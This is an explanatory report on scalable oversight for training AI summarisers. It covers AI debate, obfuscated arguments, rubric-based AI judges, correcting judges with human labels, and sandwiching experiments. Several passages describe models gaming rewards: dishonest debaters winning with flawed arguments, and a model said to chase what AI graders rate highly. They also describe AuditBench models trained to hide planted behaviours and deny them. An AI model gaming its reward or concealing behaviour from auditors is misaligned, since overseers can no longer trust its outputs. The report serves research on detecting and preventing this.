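With debate, people who had not read the story were almost as accurate as people who had. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model standing in for the judge rated highest. More persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Ordinary RLHF on uninformed ratings resembles consultancy because it trains one model to convince a judge, with no opposing model to dispute its arguments.

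Kenton and colleagues then tested debate on nine tasks, using weaker AI models as judges and Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. When only the debaters could see a text, the judges also did better with debate than answering alone, though worse than when they were given the text. On tasks such as mathematics and science questions, where the judges saw everything the debaters saw, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone.

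The difference makes sense because a verified quotation gives the judge a new fact. In a mathematics debate, the judge already has all the facts but lacks the skill to use them, and may need that same skill to tell which argument is right. This may be why arguments for both sides did not help Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, who could search the web themselves. It may also explain part of Parrish and colleagues' result, since later authors group those studies with ones in which the judge could see the passage.

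Khan and colleagues' results are encouraging for a rater who hasn't read the archive, because their judges hadn't read the stories either. But the archive is about 57,000 times longer than one of those stories, and each story came with a question and two answers, one of which was known to be right. The debating models of 2024 are also obsolete. Newer ones should be better at finding evidence, and also at making a false case look sound.

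Kenton and colleagues also tested models that chose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. When the model faced an opponent, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often and accepted right ones only slightly less often. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for AI judges of claims about COVID and climate. A single adviser helped more than debate when it was right and did much more harm when it was wrong. However, GPT-4o's verdicts in debates depended partly on who spoke first.

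More recent evidence suggests that human judges benefit from debate more reliably than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and over 40 experiments with AI judges, on debates about scientific and technological discoveries. Results for AI judges varied by model. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance. A developer who tests debate with AI judges to save money may therefore misjudge how well it works with human judges.

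### Using debate to produce training rewards

Most of these experiments tested whether a judge could find the right answer. A developer doing RLHF instead needs a reliable reward for an answer that a model has already given. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate for this purpose.

One copy of a strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and another copy acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its answer without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers a program can check. The judge saw the whole problem, so debate could not help by revealing text the judge hadn't seen.

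Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also read samples of the judges' reasoning to see how often a judge had worked through the problem on its own before reaching a correct verdict.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Gain from adding a critic, in points | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself, without and with a critic |
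|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (within the noise) | 82% → 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (within the noise) | 67% → 53% |

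Where debate worked, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. For training, this is more useful than rejecting fewer right solutions, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

In both of the last two pairings, debate failed because the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and because the judge stopped checking what the critic said and began to summarise it. All five strong models were better at checking solutions than at producing them. This is a common argument for using AI critics, but it did not predict where debate would help. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but Elasky and colleagues sensibly suggest measuring, before using debate on a new task, whether the critic is better than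 the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

The debate added almost nothing after the critic's opening statement. Judges who saw only the solution and that statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Using the extra computation for a second solver instead of a critic did not produce as large a gain on the programming tasks. So the gain came from a single independent critique, which a developer can get with less computation from the AI critics described in the previous section.

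Nobody in this study trained a model on the resulting rewards. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that training by debate could help make AI systems honest, but Elasky and colleagues point out that this argument also depends on assumptions about whether training converges and whether the models explore enough. The study's tasks also allowed a judge to work through the code or the puzzle on its own. A rater judging an archive summary can check an objection only by opening the pages, and a rater who stops opening them will probably do no better than the judges in the last two rows.

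### Obfuscated arguments

A false case can win a debate even when the judge is careful and the other model is honest. Irving told 80,000 Hours that his team at OpenAI discovered this when Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems, before a judge who did not know the answers. She found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop all but one. In that one, the dishonest debater made a long, complicated argument for a false answer, with a flaw that neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that something was probably wrong, and the dishonest one would reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

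This is called an obfuscated argument. It breaks the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because the dishonest debater doesn't have to be able to locate the error. Cross-examination doesn't help either, since that debater would rate each step as likely to be true as anyone else would.

In the archive, Model A might argue that the minister never learned of the evictions. It could support this with 200 inferences about who was on leave, who received which file and which office passed letters on. Suppose one inference is wrong, and the conclusion depends on all of them. Model B rates the conclusion as probably false, but if it can check only one inference, chosen at random, it has a 0.5% chance of finding the error. If it can check 20, it has a 10% chance. A judge who sees B check 20 inferences without finding an error will probably side with A.

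A claim that rests on one memo is much less vulnerable to this problem, because both models can easily find the evidence. Developers can reduce the risk by requiring summaries to support each claim with a few documents and to mark longer chains of inference as uncertain. That rule would exclude some true conclusions, since investigators sometimes need hundreds of small clues to reach them.

The experiments above provide little reassurance because their debates were short and left a dishonest debater little room for an argument with hundreds of steps.

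### The prover-estimator protocol

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different kind of debate, called prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to find the flaw. The prover then challenges one of those probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

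Suppose A's conclusion depends on 100 inferences all being correct. B can't find a flaw in any of them, so it gives each one a 99% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and the judge should not accept the conclusion. To win, A would have to show that B's estimate for a particular inference is too low. But if A doesn't know where the flaw is, it can't tell which of B's estimates are wrong, or in which direction.

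The same arithmetic can hurt an honest prover. If each of the 100 inferences is 99.9% likely to be correct, the conclusion is 90% likely, but an estimator who rates each inference less than one percentage point too low can make the conclusion look unlikely. The guarantee therefore requires stability, which means that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion's probability much. A conclusion that three documents support independently is stable. If each document has a 90% chance of proving the point alone, the chance that at least one does is 99.9%, and that chance only falls to 99.7% if each document's is 85%.

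So the protocol could protect well-documented claims in a summary, but not a true claim that depends on a long, fragile chain of reasoning. The theory also doesn't establish how often honest arguments about real questions are stable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a later theory paper, describes the protocol as progress on obfuscated arguments. Irving, who helped design the protocol, still told 80,000 Hours a year later that "we don't have a good solution to this problem."

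### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving, by then chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records the 90-minute exchange, which covered scalable oversight at length. Yudkowsky said he expects that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligent AI. When asked to show with his hand how much he disagreed, Irving held it high.

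Researchers disagree about whether a person can safely judge a much stronger arguer. Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that a sufficiently powerful AI could talk a person into doing something dangerous through a text channel. Irving and colleagues answered in 2018 that one short sentence probably can't do this, so a manipulative model would need many, and its opponent could win by pointing out the manipulation. That answer is convincing only if the opponent recognises the manipulation and the judge is still willing to listen.

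Irving himself gave one of the better arguments for pessimism. He told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained to beat an opponent of fixed strength soon learns moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. A human judge also has a fixed strength, so debaters trained for long enough may learn to say what persuades that judge, whether or not it is true. Irving added that no current method definitely works at scale.

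Irving is carrying on because he thinks researchers can find such failures in advance. Barnes found obfuscated arguments with human debaters, years before any model could have used them on purpose, and mathematicians can now study the problem without building a dangerous system. Resolution is pursuing several lines of research at once and needs only a few of them to succeed. Irving also thinks AI developers should slow down now, so even his more hopeful view doesn't assume the research will be finished in time.

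A developer with an archive faces a milder problem, because the judge mainly lacks time to read, and today's models are not superintelligent. But the Go example still applies. If a reward model learns to predict judges' verdicts and then scores a million practice debates, the debaters can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, as summarising models do in ordinary RLHF.

### Whether debate can settle coverage

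The archive contains an answer to whether the firm knew by 1994, but not to whether the matter deserves half a page in a 20-page summary. Irving and colleagues' example of choosing a holiday suggests how debaters might argue about the second question. If the judge can compare any two destinations, a short debate can find the best one, because a model that opens with a poor choice loses to a model that names a better one. In a debate about a summary, B could propose replacing the quarrel over office space with the compensation decisions. The judge then compares two topics, which is much easier than deciding what matters most in a million pages.

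Ordinary debate can settle some of the facts behind a swap. If the models disagree about how many residents complained, they can repeatedly halve the archive to find a letter they count differently. A slow change in how officials worded their refusals is harder to establish, because each model could present letters chosen to support its case. Irving and colleagues noted a similar problem with random processes, where a dishonest model can choose a plausible but unrepresentative sample. The easy remedy for an archive is to have a program draw letters at random from each year.

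Weighing the facts is harder. Irving and colleagues thought debate would work when considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition, and were unsure about other cases. The value of a summary isn't the sum of its paragraphs' values, because a second paragraph about the same scandal is worth less than the first. A summary can also favour the ministry overall even though no single swap would improve it. B can object to the overall balance, but that dispute never narrows to one passage the judge can read.

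The verdict also depends on whose priorities the judge applies. Debate can establish that the ministry left 30,000 complaints unanswered and that one ruling ruined a family, but not which is more important for the client to know. If a paid rater decides without instructions from the client, the models will learn the rater's priorities. Irving and colleagues also warn that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and suggest taking a majority vote among several judges. That would reduce the effect of individual quirks, but it would not correct a bias that most of the judges share.

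An omission that neither model detects never comes up in the debate. Irving and colleagues recommend having a model debate a copy of itself so that neither side is stronger, but the copies will then share blind spots. A critic can also share blind spots with the model it reviews.

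## Replacing most human ratings with AI judges and written rubrics

A debate still needs a judge, and paid raters who don't know the client's priorities will apply their own. Instead, people can write down what a good summary must do and have an AI judge score or compare outputs in place of a rater. The judge often applies a rubric, a written list of criteria that are usually weighted. People then spend their time writing the standard and checking the judge, and the developer can score a million practice summaries without a million human ratings.

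### AI feedback against written principles

Anthropic researchers used this division of labour in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without paying people to rate thousands of them. They wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution. A model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against one of the principles and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, the model chose which of two answers fitted a principle better, and a reward model was trained on those choices. People still compared answers for helpfulness.

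*RLAIF* (2023), by researchers at Google, compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback with reinforcement learning from human feedback on summarizing Reddit posts, the task Stiennon and colleagues used. Raters preferred each of the two resulting models to the starting model about 70% of the time, and had no clear preference between the resulting models.

A judge can read a whole Reddit post, so this result covers only cases where the source is short. An AI judge given only two summaries of an archive has no more information about which is more accurate than a rater who has not opened the archive. A rubric can help because its author can put facts from the source into the criteria.

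### How a rubric becomes a reward

One of the clearest accounts comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each prompt has its own criteria. An AI judge marks each criterion c as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share that the output meets:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Gunjal and colleagues used four weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are common mistakes the output should avoid. A very short rubric for the archive might score two summaries like this:

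| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the residents' account of the evictions | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Names the office that stopped the compensation payments | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how the ministry was organised | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Accuses no official without citing a page | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Summary A wins although it leaves out the residents' account, which the client called essential. If the client thinks that omission ruins a summary, the developer shouldn't use a weighted average alone. The developer could give a reward of zero to any summary that leaves out the account.

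Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge all the criteria at once and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, and they found fixed weights harder to tune. But it leaves the weighting of the criteria to the AI judge, and the client may want to control that.

One study trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when trained on an AI judge's direct scores, without a rubric, and 34.8% when trained on the physicians' rubrics. Training on AI-written rubrics gave 35.9% if the AI had seen a reference answer when it wrote them, and 32.0% if it hadn't. The test used rubrics too, which probably favoured models trained on them, but rubric training also improved results on multiple-choice science questions.

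The reference answer matters even more when the model is summarizing an archive. "States how many complaints the ministry answered" is a poor criterion, because a summary with an invented number meets it. "States that the ministry answered about 4,000 of 34,000 complaints" is much better, and a judge can apply it in seconds by reading only the summary. Somebody has to read the archive to write the second criterion, but judges can then apply it to every summary the model produces.

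Developers can combine rubrics with checks that a program can run, such as whether each quotation appears on the cited page. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which rewards from a mix of checkable problems and rubric-scored questions did better than rewards from either kind alone.

### Who writes the criteria, and how long it takes

The best evidence on how long rubrics take to write comes from a benchmark for "deep research" agents, which search the web over many steps and write long answers with citations. For this benchmark, *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks. One person drafted the question and its criteria, a second criticised them until both were satisfied, and a third reviewed the result. The project took over 2,800 hours, including writing the questions,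 or about 28 hours per task and a little over an hour per criterion.

Each task has between 20 and 43 criteria, with weights from −5 to 5. Criteria with negative weights deduct points for likely mistakes. Criteria weighted −5, −4, 4 or 5 are mandatory, and the rest are optional. The best research agents of 2025 met less than 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed implicit context and reasoned poorly about what they had found. Implicit context is what an informed reader would expect without asking for it, such as the side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment.

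Sharma and colleagues had people write every criterion from scratch, to avoid anchoring them to an AI's suggestions. Their writers had technical backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, but were not specialists in each question. For an archive, the developer would want someone who knows what displaced residents, their lawyers or a historian would look for.

Writing rubrics for 2,000 archives at 28 hours each would take 56,000 hours. That is more than twice the upper limit for the book project but less than the 72,000 hours needed to check every claim in 2,000 comparisons, and a judge can use each rubric to score any number of summaries. But the estimate is too low for archives, because Sharma and colleagues' writers could look up their subjects on the web, where other people had already described them, and nobody has described the contents of an unread archive.

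A single general rubric for all archives would take almost no work to write. Gunjal and colleagues tested a similar approach, using a fixed list of generic criteria such as being concise and correct. It did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed each question's specific requirements.

### Judges that read the source

An AI judge given the source text would not depend on the facts in the rubric, so it matters how well reward models work on long inputs. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a test with up to 128,000 tokens of source text. The models had to pick the better of two answers, mostly by writing a verdict and an explanation.

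In a first experiment, on questions about a single document and on reasoning problems, most models did well when the source had fewer than 1,000 tokens, and one was almost always right. At 4,000 tokens, or about ten pages, all of them fell below 50%. A wider test with more kinds of task gave a more mixed picture:

| Model | Accuracy at 4,000 tokens | At 32,000 | At 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 32.8% | 36.5% |
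| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.4% | 64.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 56.5% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.9% | 23.4% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3 8B after long-context training | 60.3% | 53.3% | 87.0% |

Many models ignored the source or failed to give a verdict in the required form, and some wrote an explanation that contradicted their own choice, so scores far below 50% don't mean that a model preferred the worse answer. The rise to 81% for the two strongest untrained models is odd, since a longer source should not make judging easier. The longest examples probably contained easier pairs.

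The training that improved Qwen3 had two stages. In the first, Tang and colleagues selected the passages relevant to a judgement and had a strong model judge from those alone. They then restored the irrelevant text and trained the smaller model to reach the same verdict from the full document. In the second stage, several models scored each answer separately, and the smaller model learned to prefer explanations that agreed with the majority's verdict. The training took at most 36 hours on eight graphics processors. It reduced accuracy on short texts only slightly, although Qwen3 lost about three points.

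Another experiment tested whether the better judge also produced better training data. A model wrote two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts, and the judge chose which one the model would learn from. Training on these choices improved the model, while ordinary reward models built for short texts gave no useful guidance.

Results were less impressive for summaries. The trained models chose the better summary 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 62% for the best untrained model and 50% for chance. "Better" here means scoring higher on an automatic measure, such as word overlap with a reference summary, so these figures are weak evidence of what a careful reader would prefer. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones should do better.

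The archive is about 3,000 times longer than the longest input in the test. An AI judge could still check a claim by reading the cited page and the file around it, and this kind of training should help it ignore the rest of the file. But the first stage works only if someone can pick out the passages that matter, which is the unsolved problem in judging coverage of an archive.

### How well AI judges agree with people

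An AI judge can't be expected to agree with raters more often than they agree with one another. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed people comparing two long answers about documents such as news articles and research papers. A comparison took 419 seconds on average, and the raters' agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the two answers won about equally often, the raters agreed on roughly 74% of pairs. By this measure, an AI judge that agrees with a rater 70% of the time is nearly as good as a second rater.

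Rubrics seem to improve AI judges' agreement with human judgment. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that medical practitioners had approved, made altered versions, and had AI judges score both. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

AI judges also have biases that more data won't remove. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that they tend to prefer longer answers, answers by models similar to themselves, and whichever answer comes first. The developer can easily handle the bias towards the first answer by running each comparison in both orders and counting it as a tie if the verdict changes. A 20-page limit prevents crude padding.

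Self-preference is harder to remove. A developer can use another company's model as the judge, but companies train on much of the same text, so their models may misread the same documents. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. If they calculated it by scoring each answer as right or wrong, then when one model was wrong, the other was also wrong about 74% of the time. Unassisted raters were wrong on 63% of the items Sonnet got wrong. A second model is therefore better than no check, but it catches fewer of the first model's mistakes than people do.

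When training rewards flaws that a judge overlooks, the model will learn to produce more of them, as with any over-optimised reward. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this has happened to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. He writes that the model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression of the finished product, and he has no direct evidence about how OpenAI trained it.

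### Judging which work matters

Most criteria in a good rubric are about whether something is present, and current models judge that fairly well. Deciding what should be present is a different skill. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured something close to it by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them. At first, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. They then discussed their scores in pairs, which revealed real differences of opinion but also showed that some people had misread a proposal. Agreement was 68% among the judgements they were strongly confident in after the discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs and raised the estimate to 77%.

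The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. Nearly all the others scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on other tasks.

With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points, so the test can't rank the models. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each proposal answers it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

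Even so, generally capable models still lack this kind of judgement. Judging whether the compensation decisions matter more than the quarrel over office space is easier than ranking research proposals, and a model that knows the client's purpose would probably get it right. Judging whether a slow change in the wording of refusals matters more than a second housing scandal is more like the TASTE task. A developer should have the AI judge check whether each topic appears in the summary, and have the client decide how much each topic counts.

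### Checking an AI judge with few human labels

Suppose a model has written 500 summaries of 200 claims each, and an AI judge has checked all 100,000 claims against their cited pages. It calls 4% of them false. People can't repeat all that work, but they can check a random sample and use it to correct the judge's figure. The method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, building on older methods from survey sampling:

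estimate = judge's average over everything + average of (human − judge) on the labelled sample

Raters check 500 claims, one drawn at random from each summary, which takes 45 hours at 5.4 minutes a claim. They find 20 claims false that the judge had passed, and they pass 5 that the judge had called false. In this sample, the judge's rate of false claims is too low by (20 − 5)/500, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 7% instead of 4%.

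The uncertainty depends on how much the human and the judge differ from claim to claim. The variance of the difference is 25/500 − 0.03² = 0.049, which gives a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.049/500) ≈ 1.9 points

The judge's average over 100,000 claims adds almost nothing to this. If the developer had ignored the judge and used only the 500 human verdicts, the variance would have been 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.065 and the margin about 2.2 points. The judge's 100,000 verdicts were therefore worth about 160 extra human checks, or 14 hours of work. The gain is larger with a better judge, and a bad one makes the estimate worse:

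| Errors by the judge on the 500 checked claims, if 7% of claims are false | Margin |
|---|---|
| 3 false claims passed, 2 true claims rejected | 0.9 points |
| 20 false claims passed, 5 true claims rejected | 1.9 points |
| 20 false claims passed, 20 true claims rejected | 2.5 points |
| No judge, human verdicts only | 2.2 points |

A later version of the method adjusts how much weight the judge receives, which prevents the loss in the third row.

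The judge in the example agrees with people on 475 of the 500 claims, or 95%. Most of the claims are true, so a judge that passed every claim would still agree with people 93% of the time. If the judge rejects 20 claims, it catches only 15 of the 35 false ones. Developers should therefore ask how many false claims a judge catches before they treat high agreement as evidence that it works.

The correction is valid only if raters check a random sample and judge it correctly. If they miss half of the false claims, the corrected rate will be about half of what it should be. The correction also becomes outdated as a model trains against the judge, because the model will make more of the mistakes that the judge misses. Raters therefore need to check a new sample after each round of training.

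### Training on corrected AI labels

A corrected error rate tells the developer how good a set of summaries is, but training needs to know which of two summaries is better. Xia and colleagues carry the same correction over to training. Their first method starts from direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. For each comparison, the training loss is a penalty for favouring the output that lost. The corrected loss is

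average loss on the AI's labels − average of w × (loss with the AI's label − loss with the human's label)

The second average covers only comparisons that people have also judged. If the AI judge always favours confident summaries and people don't, this term measures the resulting distortion in the loss and, on average, removes it from all the data. Xia and colleagues warn that adding some human comparisons to a large set of AI ones does not generally remove the distortion. In a pool of 500 human comparisons and 20,000 by the judge, people would supply only 2.4% of the labels.

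The weight w is needed when the outputs people judged came from a different model, such as an older version. It is the product of two ratios, one for each output in the comparison. Each ratio is the current model's probability of writing that output divided by the other model's. If the current model is twice as likely as the older one to write each of two summaries, the comparison between them gets a weight of four.

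A second method drops the Bradley–Terry formula and directly estimates how often people would prefer the trained model's outputs to a reference model's. Xia and colleagues prove that, for two fixed models and under conditions that include an accurate enough judge, no estimator of the same general kind can be more precise than this one in large samples. The proof applies to measuring a model's quality but not to training the model.

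In experiments on summaries, short dialogues and texts with a required sentiment, both methods performed nearly as well as training on all the available clean labels, some of which came from a model used in place of people.

The theory assumes that people and the AI judge receive the same mix of prompts, so ratings of short reports can't correct a judge's errors on archives. It also assumes that the human labels are right. If raters compare archive summaries without opening the archive, the method will replace the judge's biases with theirs, so the comparisons have to come from people who have checked the claims. At 36 hours for each pair of summaries, 500 comparisons would take 18,000 hours. That is within the book project's budget, but the comparisons would correct the judge only on accuracy.

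### What the author of a rubric does not know

Critics can object that rubrics only move the problem from the rater to the rubric's author, who can't list what they did not know was in the archive. If nobody has heard of the residents' complaints, no criterion mentions them, and an AI judge will give full marks to a summary that omits them. Training may even make the omission more likely, because the summary has only 20 pages and a paragraph about the complaints takes space from topics that earn points.

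Defenders can reply that a rubric's author doesn't have to write it from memory. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that "rubric construction is itself a research problem". In their method, an AI agent searches for evidence about the task in many steps, each building on the last. It collects facts, requirements and common mistakes, and turns them into equally weighted criteria that a judge can check one at a time.

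An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 tasks with such rubrics written by GPT-5 scored 73.7 on ResearchQA and 43.0 on DeepResearchBench, two tests of long research answers. The best models of similar size scored more than three points lower on each, although they were trained on at least 16,000 examples. This is good evidence that research improves rubrics. But the agent researched subjects that people had already written about, and such sources usually indicate what matters, while the letters in an archive come without commentary.

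For an archive, the agent would have to read the files and notice the complaints by itself, as the summarising model did. But the agent isn't limited to 20 pages, so it can record every group of similar letters and count them before anyone decides whether they matter. It can propose 300 criteria with page references, and the client can strike out the trivial ones in an afternoon. People who would never have thought to ask about complaints will probably recognise their importance when they see the number 34,000.

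The developer can also use several agents, but this helps less than one might expect because the agents can miss the same topics. Suppose each agent finds 60% of the important topics. If their mistakes were independent, three agents would together miss only 0.4³, or about 6%. But suppose 30% of the important topics are ones that no agent detects, such as a gradual change in the wording of refusals. The three together will then miss about 30%, even though each can still find 60% of the total by finding most of the others.

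Mei and colleagues also had the model under training write its own rubrics, which removes the need for a stronger model. The first round improved its scores on reasoning tests but lowered them on research tasks, and later rounds recovered much of the loss. This would be risky on an archive, because a model that overlooks the letters headed "petition" would also write the rubrics for judging its own summaries.

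A client can write some criteria without knowing what is in the archive. For example, the client can require the summary to report "any large group of people who made the same complaint, and what happened to them". This criterion covers the residents even if the client has never heard of them. But a judge that reads only the summary can't tell whether such a group exists, so an AI reader must still search the archive before anyone can apply the criterion.

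People can test a rubric the same way they test a finished summary, by reading random pages. If a rater keeps finding complaints that no criterion mentions, the rubric's author can add a criterion for them. The correction applies to every summary the judge scores from then on, so those hours of reading are far more valuable than the same hours spent on a single summary. But random pages still miss rare documents, and if the AI readers missed them too, the rubric will omit them and the judge won't reward a summary for reporting them.

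## Testing whether an evaluation procedure gives right answers

Critics, debates and rubrics can all produce a verdict on an archive summary, but only someone who had read the million pages could tell whether the verdict is right. A developer who had such a person available would not need these procedures. Agreement among raters doesn't show that the verdict is right, because ten raters who all see the pages chosen by one AI critic can agree and still be wrong.

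A developer can instead test the procedure on a task where someone already knows the right answer. This could be a smaller task that experts can judge, or the real task with known faults added, similar to planting facts to test a summary's coverage.

The planted fault can also be in a model. For Anthropic's *AuditBench* (2026), researchers trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They confirmed with separate tests that each version had its behaviour, and trained the versions not to admit it when asked. In one group, this last step reduced confessions from about 51% of test questions to about 2%. Because the researchers know what they hid, they can score an auditor by what it finds. For the archive, a developer could train a copy of the summarising model to play down complaints against the ministry, then see whether raters using the procedure notice.

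### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) proposed the best-known test of the other kind. Its main example is medical advice. GPT-3 had been trained on far more medical text than most people ever read, but it did not reliably give good advice. In the test, people without medical training try to get good advice out of such a model, and doctors judge the results only at the end, so that the test shows what the non-experts can do without them. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'.

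A commenter on Cotra's post pointed out that an easy way to get non-experts is to give people who could do the task too little time or withhold some of the facts. This suits long documents well, because the "expert" can be anyone who has had time to read the source.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first sandwiching experiment. They hired five people for each of two tasks. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions ranging from school subjects to professional ones. The other was QuALITY, a reading test, with a limit of five minutes per question, which was too short to read the whole story. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model, which was given the story for QuALITY questions. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it.

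| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, vote weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with an unreliable model did better than either the people or the model alone. On QuALITY, the vote of unassisted people was right 50% of the time. The vote of four assisted people closed 83% of the gap between that score and the score of readers with unlimited time.

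But the participants were also too sure of themselves. On 89 QuALITY questions, their combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but was right only 88% of the time. They were told the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. A rater judging an archive summary never gets that feedback. The table also leaves out one participant from each task who did very well without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Bowman and colleagues removed them because a sandwiching experiment needs non-experts, but acknowledge that removing them made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless.

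The participants' notes are still useful. On QuALITY, participants asked the model for a quotation and then searched the story for it, much as a rater would check a page reference. They found the model less helpful on questions open to interpretation, such as what a story's message was. On those, it tended to invent things or rely on weak hints. Questions about coverage of an archive are closer to this kind.

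The percentages are now out of date. By 2024, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, without human help, had passed the estimated QuALITY score for people with unlimited time, so researchers can no longer use the test to sandwich a strong model.

### Accepting the model's answer as the score to beat

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed Bowman and colleagues' data in *Confirmation bias* and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the result. On MMLU, assisted participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But participants could also have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy takes no skill at judging a model, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

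Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge, on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. In the first experiment, 192 people chatted with a model for about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75%. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand helped people when the model was wrong, but did not improve their accuracy overall.

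The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each saw the model's answers to 48 questions and researched the questions online. They spent about 20 minutes on each question, or about 1,700 hours altogether. They were right on 74%, or 73% when they also had the model's suggestions of what to check. They would have scored slightly higher by accepting the model's answer every time. The research also made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

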